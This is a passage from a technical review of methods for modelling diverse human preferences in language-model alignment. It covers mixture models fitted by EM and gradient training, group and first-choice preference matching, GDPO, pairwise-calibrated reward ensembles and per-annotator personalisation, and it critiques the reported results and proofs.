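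Chidambaram and colleagues published the method at AISTATS in May 2026. The printed algorithm omits β from the choice probabilities, although the derivation includes it. Implementations should restore it, because with the paper's β of 0.1, omitting it turns odds of 2 to 1 into about 1,000 to 1 and makes the responsibilities nearly as hard as those in MaxMin-RLHF.

They ran five rounds of EM on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight language model, with the simulated annotators from four countries. Each annotator answered 32 questions. For every country, they evaluated whichever policy suited its annotators best. The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly:

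| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy for everyone | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Two clusters, one DPO policy each | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| DPO with the true countries | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |

EM-DPO did better than the single policy for Britain, the smallest group, and for Pakistan, but worse for Indonesia and Mexico. Even training with the true countries raised the average by only one percentage point, so the experiment left little room for improvement. Simple clustering of the texts that annotators preferred did almost as well as EM.

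EM-DPO looks stronger on a different measure, the average gap in implied reward between the chosen and rejected responses. For Pakistan, the gap was 1.62 with EM-DPO, 1.19 with the single policy and 1.18 when training used the true countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO found structure within countries that the labels miss. But the gap is weak evidence for hidden structure, because a policy can widen it just by moving further from the starting model, and EM-DPO was no more accurate than training with the true countries.

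### Gradient training in MiCRo

It is also possible to maximise the mixture's likelihood directly, without alternating steps. Shen and colleagues do this in MiCRo. They freeze a reward model with 3 billion parameters and train several small linear layers, or heads, on top of it, each of which outputs one component's reward. A small network called the router outputs the mixing weights for each prompt. For a comparison in which the annotator chose A over B, the loss is

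−log(sum over k of α_k(x) × P_k(A over B)) + 0.5 × sum over k of α_k(x) × log α_k(x)

The first part is the usual negative log-likelihood. Its gradient with respect to one head's parameters is the gradient for that head as the only model, multiplied by the head's responsibility. Gradient descent therefore trains each head in proportion to its responsibility, as EM does, but it updates the responsibilities continually instead of once per round.

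The second part is the negative entropy of the weights, which is lowest when all heads have equal weight. Shen and colleagues add it so that no head dominates, but as a result the weights no longer estimate population shares. In the two-type population, changing the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to equal values lowers this part of the loss by 0.01 per comparison. If the comparisons carry no annotator identities, this change need not worsen the fit, because two suitably chosen heads with equal weights also reproduce all three pooled pair probabilities. Training to the optimum would therefore produce a 50-50 split.

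Shen and colleagues evaluated MiCRo's trained heads by picking the best one for each attribute and averaging the accuracies, which gave 92.1% on RPR and 81.1% on HelpSteer2. These figures are upper limits, since choosing the best head requires the test labels. By the same measure, MiCRo beat a mixture whose weights ignore the prompt by only 5.5% on RPR and 1.1% on HelpSteer2, so most of the benefit came from having several heads.

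A later routing step teaches the router to choose heads from a description of the criterion. For each labelled example, it updates the weights by

new weight of head k ∝ old weight × P_k^(1/τ)

where P_k is the probability that head k gave to the annotator's choice. This is the Hedge algorithm, a standard way to shift weight towards whichever predictors have done well. The router then learns to output the updated weights when it receives the prompt and description. If the temperature τ is 1, the formula is exactly the E-step. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 on HelpSteer2 and 0.0001 on RPR, which makes the update close to hard assignment. At 0.001, a head that gave the annotator's choice a probability of 0.70 outweighs one that gave it 0.69 by more than a million to one, if they started level.

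The router does not always find the right head. On RPR's creativity comparisons, the best head scored 90.3%, but the router scored 62.9% after 50 examples per attribute and 66.7% after 150, both below the 68.1% of a single reward model. On average, the routed mixture, MiCRo, scored about two points lower than ARMO on RPR, where ARMO scored 84.0%, and about seven points higher on HelpSteer2, where ARMO scored 71.1%. ARMO is a larger reward model trained on more than 500,000 detailed ratings.

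Training on one dataset and testing on another gives a more conservative estimate of the gain over a single model. When trained on HelpSteer2 and tested on RPR, MiCRo scored 81.3%, about four percentage points more than the single model. With a much larger training set from mixed sources, MiCRo scored 81.1% and the single model 80.0%.

### Bad starts, collapse and interchangeable labels

All the methods that increase the likelihood step by step depend on where they start. The worst start makes all types identical. Every annotator's responsibilities then equal the mixing weights, so the M-step fits the same model to every type, and EM never separates them. For the 70 annotators, EM could get stuck at a model in which both types choose A over B half the time and A over C four times out of seven. That model predicts that 20 annotators choose A both times, but 25 did. The extra five are part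 of the evidence for types, and EM can use that evidence only if the types' models start out different.

The printed version of EM-DPO starts with identical copies of the starting model and equal weights, so only randomness in training could make the copies differ. Chidambaram and colleagues used K-means clustering to assign annotators their initial types in their experiments, and they list sensitivity to the starting point among the method's limitations. They propose demographic data or a language model's judgment as other sources for the initial guess. With small models, the standard remedy is to run EM from many random starts and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. This takes much more computation when every M-step trains several language models.

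The fit can also fail because one component takes over. A type that happens to fit slightly better early on receives more responsibility and a larger mixing weight, which raises its responsibility further and leaves the other types with less and less data to train on. MiCRo's entropy term is one remedy. In the classical fits, a Dirichlet prior has a similar effect because it adds imaginary annotators to each type. With 70 real annotators and two types, a prior worth ten annotators per type would keep a type with no real members at a weight of 10/90, or 11%, in Mollica and Tardella's update. Their own analyses used a flat prior, which adds no imaginary annotators.

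If none of the few annotators in a small type ever chose C, the best fit gives C a strength of zero for that type, so the model gives any later choice of C by that type a probability of zero. A gamma prior prevents this by adding a fraction of an imaginary choice to every response.

The arbitrary numbering of the types doesn't affect a single fit, but it causes problems when an analyst averages several fits or many draws from a sampler. If half the draws of the two-type population have the types in one order and half in the other, both types appear to rank A first with probability 0.35, B with 0.30 and C with 0.35, and the average hides their disagreement. Mollica and Tardella therefore relabel the draws before averaging them, and they got very similar results from several relabelling algorithms. Sorting types by mixing weight is simpler, but it becomes unreliable when two weights are close.

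### How many types to fit

The likelihood alone cannot settle the number of types K. An extra type can always copy an existing one and share its weight, so the best attainable likelihood never falls as K grows. Analysts therefore penalise complexity or test the mixture on new data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common penalty, selects the K with the lowest value of

−2 × log-likelihood + (number of free parameters) × log(number of annotators)

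Mollica and Tardella tested such criteria on simulated data, with 100 datasets of 1,000 rankings for each true number of types from 1 to 4. About 16% of the rankings in each dataset were incomplete. BIC found the right number in at least 93% of datasets with up to three types, but in only 66% of those with four, and when it was wrong, it always chose too few. The deviance information criterion (DIC), whose penalty reflects how much the fit varies across the sampler's draws, was right in 81% of the four-type datasets. When 70% of the rankings were incomplete, the figures fell to 55% for BIC and 72% for DIC. All the rankings were simulated from Plackett-Luce mixtures, the most favourable case for any of the criteria.

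On real data, the criteria differed much more. For the car customers, BIC selected one type and DIC two. For 15,449 ballots from the American Psychological Association's 1980 election, BIC selected five types and DIC ten, while a mixture with no upper limit on K divided the voters into 86 clusters. The ten-type mixture reproduced the ballots well overall but failed when Mollica and Tardella checked it separately on voters who had ranked one, two, three or four candidates. They fitted those four groups separately, which gave 13 types in total, and consider the result a better description. A criterion can therefore select the best of the mixtures compared even when none of them describes every part of the electorate.

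BIC's penalty is little help with policies that have billions of parameters, so developers compare values of K on held-out data. Chidambaram and colleagues chose four types for both of their datasets because the reward gap rose little or not at all beyond that. Accuracy showed no trend as K increased. One dataset covered four countries, but the other had simulated annotators with only three personalities. Their validation data also came from each of the true groups, which a developer could not arrange without knowing the annotators' groups. Memory use grows in proportion to K, and training time grows at least as fast, so the computing budget may limit K before the held-out results do.

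Shen and colleagues found that too few heads reduced accuracy, while extra ones did little harm at first because they tended to receive low weights. But more heads made the router harder to train, and they suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated. Many of their ten heads on RPR were redundant. Six mostly agreed with the labels for creativity and humour and disagreed with those for clarity and factual accuracy. Three did the reverse, and one did well on clarity, accuracy and humour.

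## The case for dividing the voters: group-level distributions

An analyst who fits a mixture picks the number of types that best explains the voters' choices, then interprets the types. Researchers who divide the voters into groups instead want the trained system to give each response with a fair probability. They hold that a developer owes this fairness to groups of people, including groups too small to win a vote.

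Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two responses and a population in which slightly more than half the voters prefer the first. If training simply maximises reward, the policy always gives the first response, so nearly half the voters never get the one they prefer. If a few voters change their minds, the policy switches to always giving the second. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes the problem as procedural, because a group's influence on a single reward model grows with its share of the dataset. Training therefore puts minorities at a disadvantage even when their members agree with one another.

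These complaints call for different remedies. Kim and colleagues want proportionality, where the system gives a response about 10% of the time if 10% of voters favour it. Larger groups then still have more influence, but a majority no longer determines every response. Someone who objects to larger groups having more influence would have to give small groups more weight than their size. Most of the methods below weight groups by size, so they meet only the demand for proportionality.

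Proportionality is an old idea in voting theory. Kim and colleagues trace one rule for elections with several seats to Michael Dummett's work of 1984. The rule requires that each "solid coalition", a group of voters who prefer the same set of candidates, win seats in proportion to its size. A language model can divide probability among responses in the same way.

### Preference matching for one group

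The simplest case is a group whose choices fit one Bradley-Terry model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call a policy "preference matching" if

probability of y = e^(reward of y) / sum of e^(reward) over all responses

which is the response's strength divided by the total strength. For the A-leaning type in the two-type population, the matching policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Xiao and colleagues require this only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste. Their example is a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. Its decision could depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, so a model that reports only the majority's taste, or exaggerates it, gives bad advice.

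Standard training misses this target even with a perfect reward model. Suppose 51% of a group prefers A to B. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained policy gives A every time. With the usual penalty at β = 0.1, and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, it gives A 60% of the time. Setting β to 1 would give exactly 51%, but only because the starting model favored neither answer. If the group instead splits 60 to 40 and the starting model, which was not trained on the group's preferences, gives A only 20% of the time, then with β still at 1 the policy's odds for A are 0.2 × 0.6 to 0.8 × 0.4. It gives A 27% of the time, rather than 60%.

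In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the starting model gives one response almost no probability and training cannot restore it. When they drew two responses to the same prompt from their starting models, they often found one far more probable than the other. They suspect that length is a cause, since the probability of a text shrinks with every word added.

Their remedy is to replace the penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Training then maximises

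average of (reward of y − log π(y))

Let p be the matching distribution and Z the total strength. The reward of y is log p(y) + log Z, so the quantity above equals log Z minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from p. This divergence is zero when π equals p and positive otherwise, so the matching policy is optimal. Xiao and colleagues prove the converse, that no other regularizer makes the matching policy optimal for every reward model, apart from adding terms that leave the optimum unchanged.

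The theorem treats all responses alike, which causes problems with real text because nearly all possible strings of words are nonsense. Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, with the entropy bonus. Its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is word by word, rose above 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training. They therefore kept the bonus only for responses that were reasonably probable under the starting model, and used the ordinary penalty for the rest.

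With this compromise, the average divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B. Zero would be a perfect match, so a large gap remained. Llama-2-7B's responses also became more than twice as long. The measure compares the policy with a reward model, which may misrepresent the people who labelled the data.

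### Known labels

With several groups, a developer needs a rule for dividing the voters. The most familiar rule uses a label that people already have, such as their country, age or education. If a survey has asked each group the relevant question, its distribution is simply a count. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) gives the formula for subgroups in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes:

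group's share for an answer = total survey weight of members who gave it / total survey weight of members who answered

Survey weights correct for people the sample missed or reached too often. If three members of a group answer, with weights 1, 1 and 2, and only the third says yes, the group's share of "yes" answers is 50% rather than 33%.

Some evidence suggests that developers have to target groups explicitly to serve them evenly. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that ordinary preference training did not systematically make language models equally good at simulating the values of different countries, whether the preference labels came from humans or from another AI. In most configurations tested, the balance between countries stayed the same or got worse. *APPA* (2026), by contrast, trained on separate scores for each group, using eight countries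 in one dataset and eight US demographic groups in another. In one evaluation by country, the worst-served country's alignment score rose from 0.66–0.72 for the base models to 0.81–0.84 after training, and scores became almost equal across countries.

Labels have practical drawbacks. Developers often don't know who their annotators are, and Kim and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that they do. People who share a label can also want different things. The other rules avoid both problems by grouping people according to their preferences.

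### Group preference matching

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, an overlapping team, extended preference matching to populations that no single Bradley-Terry model can represent. Their construction has three parts. It divides the voters into groups so that, within each group, one Bradley-Terry model reproduces the share of members who prefer each response to each other response. Each group then gets its own matching distribution, p₁ to p_K. The group preference matching distribution is the average of these by head count:

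p = (size of group 1 / number of voters) × p₁ + … + (size of group K / number of voters) × p_K

In the example with colours, two voters rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. These five voters cannot form one group. All five prefer red to green, so red would need to be infinitely stronger than green, but red and green both lose to blue by three votes to two, so they would need equal strength. The same conflict arises in any group that contains both kinds of voter, so the only valid groups are unanimous, and the target is 40% red, 60% blue and no green.

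Standard reward modelling gives a different answer. If a developer turns the fitted strengths from that example directly into probabilities, the policy gives red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. Xiao and colleagues state, without a proof or an example, that reward modelling fails to recover the group preference matching distribution for some populations. The five voters are one such population, because the fit depends only on each response's total wins over its rivals. Green gets wins from the voters who put it second, although none of them would choose it from the full set.

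Xiao and colleagues prove that a suitable division always exists when every voter has a complete ranking, because each voter can be a group of one. A voter with a firm ranking prefers the higher response with probability 1, which no finite strengths can produce. The proof therefore uses strengths for which each response beats the next one down with probability 1 − ε, and then shrinks ε towards 0. For three responses and ε = 0.1, the voter's distribution is 89%, 10% and 1%. As ε shrinks, all the probability moves to the voter's favourite, and the target for the whole population becomes each response's share of first choices. Xiao and colleagues recommend these shares as a simple estimate that doesn't require identifying groups.

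They also state that the target is unique, so that any two valid divisions of the same voters lead to the same distribution. This is false as stated. Suppose one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A. The two voters split evenly on every pair, which a Bradley-Terry model with equal strengths reproduces. They therefore form a valid group, and its matching distribution gives each response probability 1/3. If each voter is a separate group instead, A and C each get probability 1/2 and B gets 0. The proof wrongly assumes that a group's matching distribution is the average of its members' distributions.

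The example that introduces the definition has a related flaw. It uses a cycle like that of Ana, Bob and Carla, and in effect groups Bob with Carla and leaves Ana on her own. Bob and Carla both prefer green to red, but they split evenly on blue against green and on blue against red. No Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences, so Bob and Carla are not a valid group, and only three groups of one satisfy the definition. Xiao and colleagues still arrive at the right target, a third for each colour, because they calculate it from first choices.

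The target would be unique under a stricter definition that required the full rankings in each group, and not just the pair shares, to follow a Plackett-Luce model. The two opposed voters could then no longer form one group, because equal strengths would require all six rankings to be equally common. In a Plackett-Luce model, a response's share of the total strength is also the share of members who rank it first. Averaging these shares across groups by head count therefore gives the first-choice shares of the whole population, however the developer divides the voters. But the developer could get the same target by counting first choices, without forming groups.

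Xiao and colleagues propose a modified reward-model loss for training towards the target. For each pair of responses i and j, it replaces the share of voters who prefer i with p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). The fitted rewards then reproduce the target, and training with the entropy bonus can transfer it to the policy. They ran no experiment with this loss, and they say the remaining challenge is estimating p in practice. Kim and colleagues say that Xiao and colleagues offer no algorithm that satisfies their own criterion.

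The averaging formula looks like a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, but Xiao and colleagues argue in an appendix that the two differ fundamentally in meaning. A mixture's components and weights are estimates, whereas group preference matching summarizes preferences that people reported. It does not model how the rankings arose, and its weights are counts of people.

That account of the weights and group membership is fair, but the claim to do without a model is less convincing, because the definition requires a Bradley-Terry model to fit every group exactly. A mixture usually requires only an approximate fit. If the members of a real group rank three or more responses differently, the group's pair shares would satisfy the Bradley-Terry ratios only by coincidence. A developer who took the definition literally would therefore mostly be left with groups of voters who already agree.

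### Division by first choice

Kim and colleagues build their groups from first choices directly. For each response y, one group contains everyone who ranks y first, and the group's weight w(y) is its share of the population. Every member prefers y to every alternative, so the group is unanimous about its favourite by construction, whatever its members think of the rest. The population's pair probabilities are the weighted average of the groups' own:

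P(A over B) = sum over groups y of w(y) × P_y(A over B)

Each group is entitled to its favourite response in proportion to its share of the voters. Voting theorists call the rule that delivers exactly these proportions a random dictatorship, because it is equivalent to drawing one voter at random and giving that voter's favourite. The rule treats every voter equally, and no group can make its favourite appear more often than the group's true share by lying about its preferences.

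The rule also avoids two problems of the single Bradley-Terry model. Red gets 40% and blue 60% whether or not green is available, because nobody ranks green first. Adding a blue bus beside the red one does not reduce the car's share.

Its main weakness is that it ignores everything below first place, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A response that every voter ranks second gets no probability, even if many voters detest the responses that others rank first. Unlike countries or age bands, the groups exist only for one prompt and one set of responses, so the same person may belong to a large group on one question and a tiny one on the next. Fairness to such groups amounts to giving each voter an equal share of the outcome.

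Another problem is that developers usually collect pairwise comparisons, which do not determine first choices. The two opposed voters above, who rank A, B, C and C, B, A, split evenly on every pair. So do two voters who rank B, A, C and C, A, B. But in the first case half the voters rank A first and nobody ranks B first, while in the second half rank B first and nobody ranks A first. No method that uses only the pooled pair shares can be right for both populations. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit for each group's share and base their policy on those limits.

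### Division by stated belief

A developer can also group people by what they say they believe. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, start from the observation that people within one country disagree, and that their opinion on an issue largely determines which response they prefer. Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), trains a model to state a belief first and then to write a response that expresses it. With x as the prompt, b as the belief and y as the response,

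p(y given x) = sum over beliefs b of p(b given x) × p(y given b and x)

The training loss has a part for each factor. The first part calibrates the beliefs by adding the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's distribution over beliefs and the group's target distribution to the usual loss for predicting the belief's text. The second is the ordinary DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt, which keeps the annotators' labels from contradicting each other. Suppose one annotator thinks the European Union has done a good job on climate change and another thinks it has done a very bad one. They will choose opposite responses from the same pair, and in ordinary DPO their labels conflict and the model ends up favoring the more common opinion. In GDPO, the model learns from one label what to write after "good job" and from the other what to write after "very bad job".

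Yao and colleagues tested the method on questions from international opinion surveys, with separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions and wrote a response for each possible answer, and the national survey results supplied the target distributions. The table gives the average distance between the model's beliefs and the target for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions:

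| Training method | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

DPO left the model's distribution of beliefs much further from the target than it had been after supervised fine-tuning, while GDPO brought it closer. During DPO training, the model increasingly favoured the responses that majorities chose, and on the minority's pairs it increasingly favoured the response that the minority had rejected. When Yao and colleagues trained with each part of the GDPO loss separately, only the calibration part brought the beliefs closer to the target. GDPO also came closest to the target on Amazon film reviews, where the belief was a rating from 1 to 5 and real users had written the text.

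The distances in the table are based on the beliefs that the models state before they respond, but the responses do not always follow those beliefs. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and it found the stated belief in only 57% to 59% of the responses from the GDPO-trained Pythia models, compared with 39% to 47% for DPO. The opinions in the responses could therefore be much further from the national distribution than the stated beliefs are.

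The paper also shows a GDPO model answering the question about the European Union with "very bad job", the view of 8% of respondents, and presents this as a sign of fair representation. A single answer cannot show that, because a calibrated model should give it about 8% of the time and a badly calibrated model could also give it.

Yao and colleagues point out two further limits. Each model serves a single group, so a developer serving three countries needs three models or some way to combine them. Most preference datasets also do not record beliefs, so Yao and colleagues suggest inferring them from the text or treating them as latent variables. With latent beliefs, the formula above would become a full mixture model, with all the estimation problems that explicit beliefs avoid.

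### Who draws the groups

One objection to all these methods is that the result depends on how the voters are grouped, so anyone who can choose between valid divisions can choose the outcome. With the two opposed voters, for example, B's probability is a third if they count as one group and zero if they count as two.

How much power this gives depends on what each group receives. If every group gets its members' first-choice shares and groups are weighted by head count, moving the boundaries does not change the average. Suppose 900 voters live in one country, where 80% want A, and 100 live in another, where 20% do. The average is 74% for A, and redrawing or abolishing the border leaves it at 74%. If the countries count equally instead, A falls to 50%. The boundaries then matter, because splitting the larger country into three equal parts with the same opinions would raise A to 65%.

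The choice of weights also affects whether anyone notices that a model does badly for a group. *MixDPO* (2026) averaged a DPO-trained model's results across annotators' levels of education in two ways, weighting either every comparison or every level equally. In two datasets, results for the levels with few annotators tended to fall below both averages. Weighting every comparison equally also gave these levels little effect on the total, so a good overall figure could hide their lower results. In GDPO, the developer can set the outcome even more directly, since Yao and colleagues allow the target distribution to come from survey counts or to be "predetermined by humans for fairness considerations", without specifying which humans would decide.

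A defender of explicit groups can reply that these decisions are at least open to challenge. If a developer weights countries equally, a critic can propose weighting them by population and calculate the difference. People can also see which group they are in and object that it is the wrong one. An estimated type is much harder to challenge. An annotator's responsibility of 0.8 for a type depends on the choices of everyone in the dataset, the number of types and perhaps the random start of the algorithm. For the American Psychological Association ballots, different methods led to very different numbers of types, and no voter could have said which number was right.

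This reply is persuasive for countries and other labels that people would recognise as their own. It also works for first choices, where the voters in effect form the groups themselves. It is much weaker for group preference matching, because a division into sets that a Bradley-Terry model happens to fit is as opaque to the people in it as any mixture, and more than one division may qualify. The reply also overstates how hard a mixture is to challenge. A developer can publish the number of types, the data and the code, so that a critic can rerun the fit with different choices. But the critic cannot easily argue that a particular person belongs in a different type, because the types are defined only by the fit.

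## The case against fixed types and fixed groups

A more basic objection is that no one has a single correct type or group. On this view, people differ by degree rather than in kind, and one person's preferences shift with the question and the occasion. A short list of types or groups would impose a structure that the population does not have. Some researchers therefore try to reproduce the disagreement without identifying who disagrees, while others give each annotator an individual position.

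### Pairwise calibration

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that fixed groups make sense only if preferences carry over from one context to the next. They add that demographic and ideological attributes explain only part of the variation in preferences, and that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Their method needs only the share of annotators who prefer each response in a pair, not the annotators' identities.

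The method represents the population by an ensemble, a small set of reward functions with weights α that sum to 1. Each function counts as a vote for the response to which it gives the higher reward. The ensemble's predicted share for A over B is therefore the total weight of the functions that rank A above B:

predicted share = sum over functions j of α_j × (1 if r_j(A) > r_j(B), otherwise 0)

An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (predicted share − true share)² is at most ε. The average is over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting model. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points.

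For the two-type population, four functions match all three pair shares exactly:

| Ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50.0% |
| B, A, C | 7.1% |
| B, C, A | 1.2% |
| C, B, A | 41.7% |

A is above B only in the first row, which gives 50%. A is above C in the first two rows, which gives 57.1%. B is above C in the first three, which gives 58.3%. An ensemble can also represent the cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla, with one function per voter and equal weights.

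The table does not describe how the two-type population works, because no annotator in it has a firm ranking. A mixture represents this inconsistency as randomness within each type, whereas an ensemble of deterministic functions represents all of it as disagreement between functions. Halpern and colleagues do not claim that their functions correspond to real types of people, and they accept any of the many ensembles that match the same pair shares. If a function sides with the minority on two prompts, the minority may consist of different people each time.

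An ensemble can match the population's preferences on every pair and still get the first-choice shares wrong, because pair shares do not determine first choices. In the table, the functions that rank A first have a total weight of 50%, those that rank B first have 8.3%, and those that rank C first have 41.7%, while the population's first-choice shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that overcoming it would require richer data, such as rankings or choices from larger sets.

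### How many functions it takes

If annotators have firm rankings of m responses to one prompt, some ensemble of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions exactly matches the share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair. The limit is 4 functions for three responses and 46 for ten. Halpern and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find such an ensemble unless P = NP, even for a single prompt and with the true shares known.

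The difficulty arises because not every set of shares is possible. If everyone prefers red to blue and blue to green, nobody with a consistent ranking can prefer green to red. A fast method for finding ensembles would also test whether a given set of shares could come from any population. The possible sets form a convex shape, and a fast test of whether a point lies inside it would give a fast way to minimise linear functions over it. Minimising one of those functions solves the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard and asks for the ordering of a network's nodes with the fewest arrows pointing backwards.

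Approximate calibration needs few reward functions. For any ε > 0, some ensemble of 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, is ε-pairwise calibrated. To prove this, suppose k annotators are drawn at random and each one's reward function gets a weight of 1/k. The ensemble's prediction on any pair is the share of those k annotators who prefer the first item. If the true share among all annotators is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The same bound holds for the average over all pairs, so at least one draw of k annotators must achieve it.

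This bound means that 25 functions are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points and 100 for an error of 5, however many annotators, prompts and responses there are. Some populations need far fewer. In the two-type population, the ranking A, B, C with a weight of 0.55 and its reverse with 0.45 give a mean squared error of 0.0014, compared with a bound of 0.125 for two functions. That is a typical error of less than four percentage points. The proof shows only that a good ensemble exists, and a developer who has no annotators' reward functions to draw from still has to find one.

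### Building an ensemble from votes

Halpern and colleagues build their ensembles one reward model at a time. They train the first to match the vote shares, using squared error. They train each later model so that σ(r(A) − r(B)) comes close to the residual, which is the observed share minus the current ensemble's prediction. They then reset all the weights to minimise the error on the training data.

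Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B and the first function ranks A higher. On its own, it predicts that 100% prefer A, so the residual is −0.4. The second model cannot output a negative probability, but the loss pushes its output down. If the data list each pair in both orders, the best output is one half plus the residual, here 0.1, so the second model ranks B higher. Weights of 0.6 on the first ranking and 0.4 on the second then reproduce the split.

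They trained ensembles of eight functions, each starting from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, on four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Judgments per pair | Average size of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

The judgments came from people in three of these datasets and from model scores in PersonalLLM. On held-out prompts from all four, two to four functions were enough to bring the error below the minimum possible with any single deterministic function. The gains tapered off at around six functions. The functions also ranked new responses differently from one another, with the smallest differences on Reddit TL;DR.

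The single deterministic function is a weak benchmark because it predicts 100% for a pair on which people split 60 to 40, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 60%. In the two-type population, the best single Bradley-Terry fit comes much closer to the pair shares than the ensemble of two rankings. The experiment therefore shows that several deterministic functions can beat one, but does not establish whether they predict vote shares better than a standard reward model. The ensemble does add a set of coherent rankings that conflict with one another, each of which can be used to train a separate policy.

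The vote shares are also noisy. With four judgments per pair, the observed share for a true 60–40 split has a variance of 0.06, so even a perfect ensemble would have an average squared error of 0.06 on such pairs.

Some of the functions might represent extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is weak for divided populations. A function is an outlier if its rate of disagreement with randomly chosen annotators exceeds β times the lowest achievable rate, plus a margin. The theorem limits the total weight of the outliers to 1/(β − 1). On MultiPref, the lowest achievable rate is about 37%, because the majority's share averages 63%. With β = 3, the threshold exceeds 100%, so no function counts as an outlier, however extreme. With β = 2, the theorem allows outliers to hold all the weight.

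### A position for every annotator

Pairwise calibration describes the population but cannot predict what a particular person will choose. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, keep the annotator identities and describe each person as a blend of K prototypes that everyone shares. In one version of the model, a prototype is an ideal point in a learned space of responses. An annotator's own ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, and the annotator prefers responses that lie closer to it. In the other version, each prototype supplies a reward, and annotator i's reward for response y is

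reward_i(y) = w_i1 × reward_1(y) + … + w_iK × reward_K(y)

The weights are non-negative, sum to 1 and describe one person, whereas a mixture's weights describe the population. The formula also averages rewards rather than choice probabilities. For someone exactly halfway between the A-leaning and C-leaning types, averaging the rewards gives A, B and C strengths of about 2.4, 3 and 2.4. This person likes B best and is equally likely to choose A or C when offered just those two, so if asked twice, they would repeat their answer half the time. A mixture that gives each type a responsibility of 0.5 for the same person assumes that they belong entirely to one type, though which one is unknown, and predicts a repeated answer 75.5% of the time.

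For a new annotator, PAL has to learn only the weights, which takes few comparisons. Chen and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a version of the data where a majority prefers longer summaries and a minority shorter ones. PAL predicted 92.8% of choices by annotators in the training data and, with ten comparisons from each new annotator, 91.6% of choices by new annotators. A personalised form of DPO predicted 91.0% for annotators in the training data but only 55.3% for new ones. It uses a generic profile for new annotators, which probably explains most of the difference between the two methods on that group.

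We can learn little from this test about whether people are blends, because the researchers who prepared the data built two opposite preferences about length into it. The best PAL model used two prototypes, so a mixture with two types would have fit the data just as well. On Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of human choices between generated images, PAL was 2.5% more accurate than the best earlier method.

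A year earlier, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, had dropped the prototypes altogether. In their model, an annotator's position is a vector z that can take any value, and the reward model receives z as an extra input. A second network, the encoder, reads several comparisons by one annotator and outputs a probability distribution over z. Training maximises

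average over z of log P(choices, given z) − distance of the encoder's distribution from a prior

This is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, like the one EM maximizes, but with the encoder's distribution in place of the responsibilities. On language datasets with conflicting preferences, Poddar and colleagues report reward predictions 10% to 25% better than those of earlier methods.

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) give a few of a new person's choices directly to a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, without a separate encoder. The transformer predicts the person's next choice without retraining. They argue that choices alone are not enough. In their proof, a one-layer network codes each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by the difference in features between the two responses, averages the results and applies a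 fixed linear formula to that average. But the average choice grows more slowly than the reward gap. It is 0.46 for a gap of 1, 0.76 for a gap of 2 and 0.96 for a gap of 4, so a linear formula that is right for weak preferences underestimates strong ones.

Response times can correct this, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the reward gap. Sun and colleagues tested this idea on 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. With 16 example choices, the transformer correctly predicted 63.1% of choices by people unlike those in training, and 70.5% when it also received response times.

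Their conclusion that adaptation from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible" goes further than the proof. Under their own assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover a person's rewards from enough choices, so the limit comes from the network they analyse, not the data. Their remedy of using response times also brings types back, because single response times are noisy and the theory averages them over many annotators who share the same rewards.

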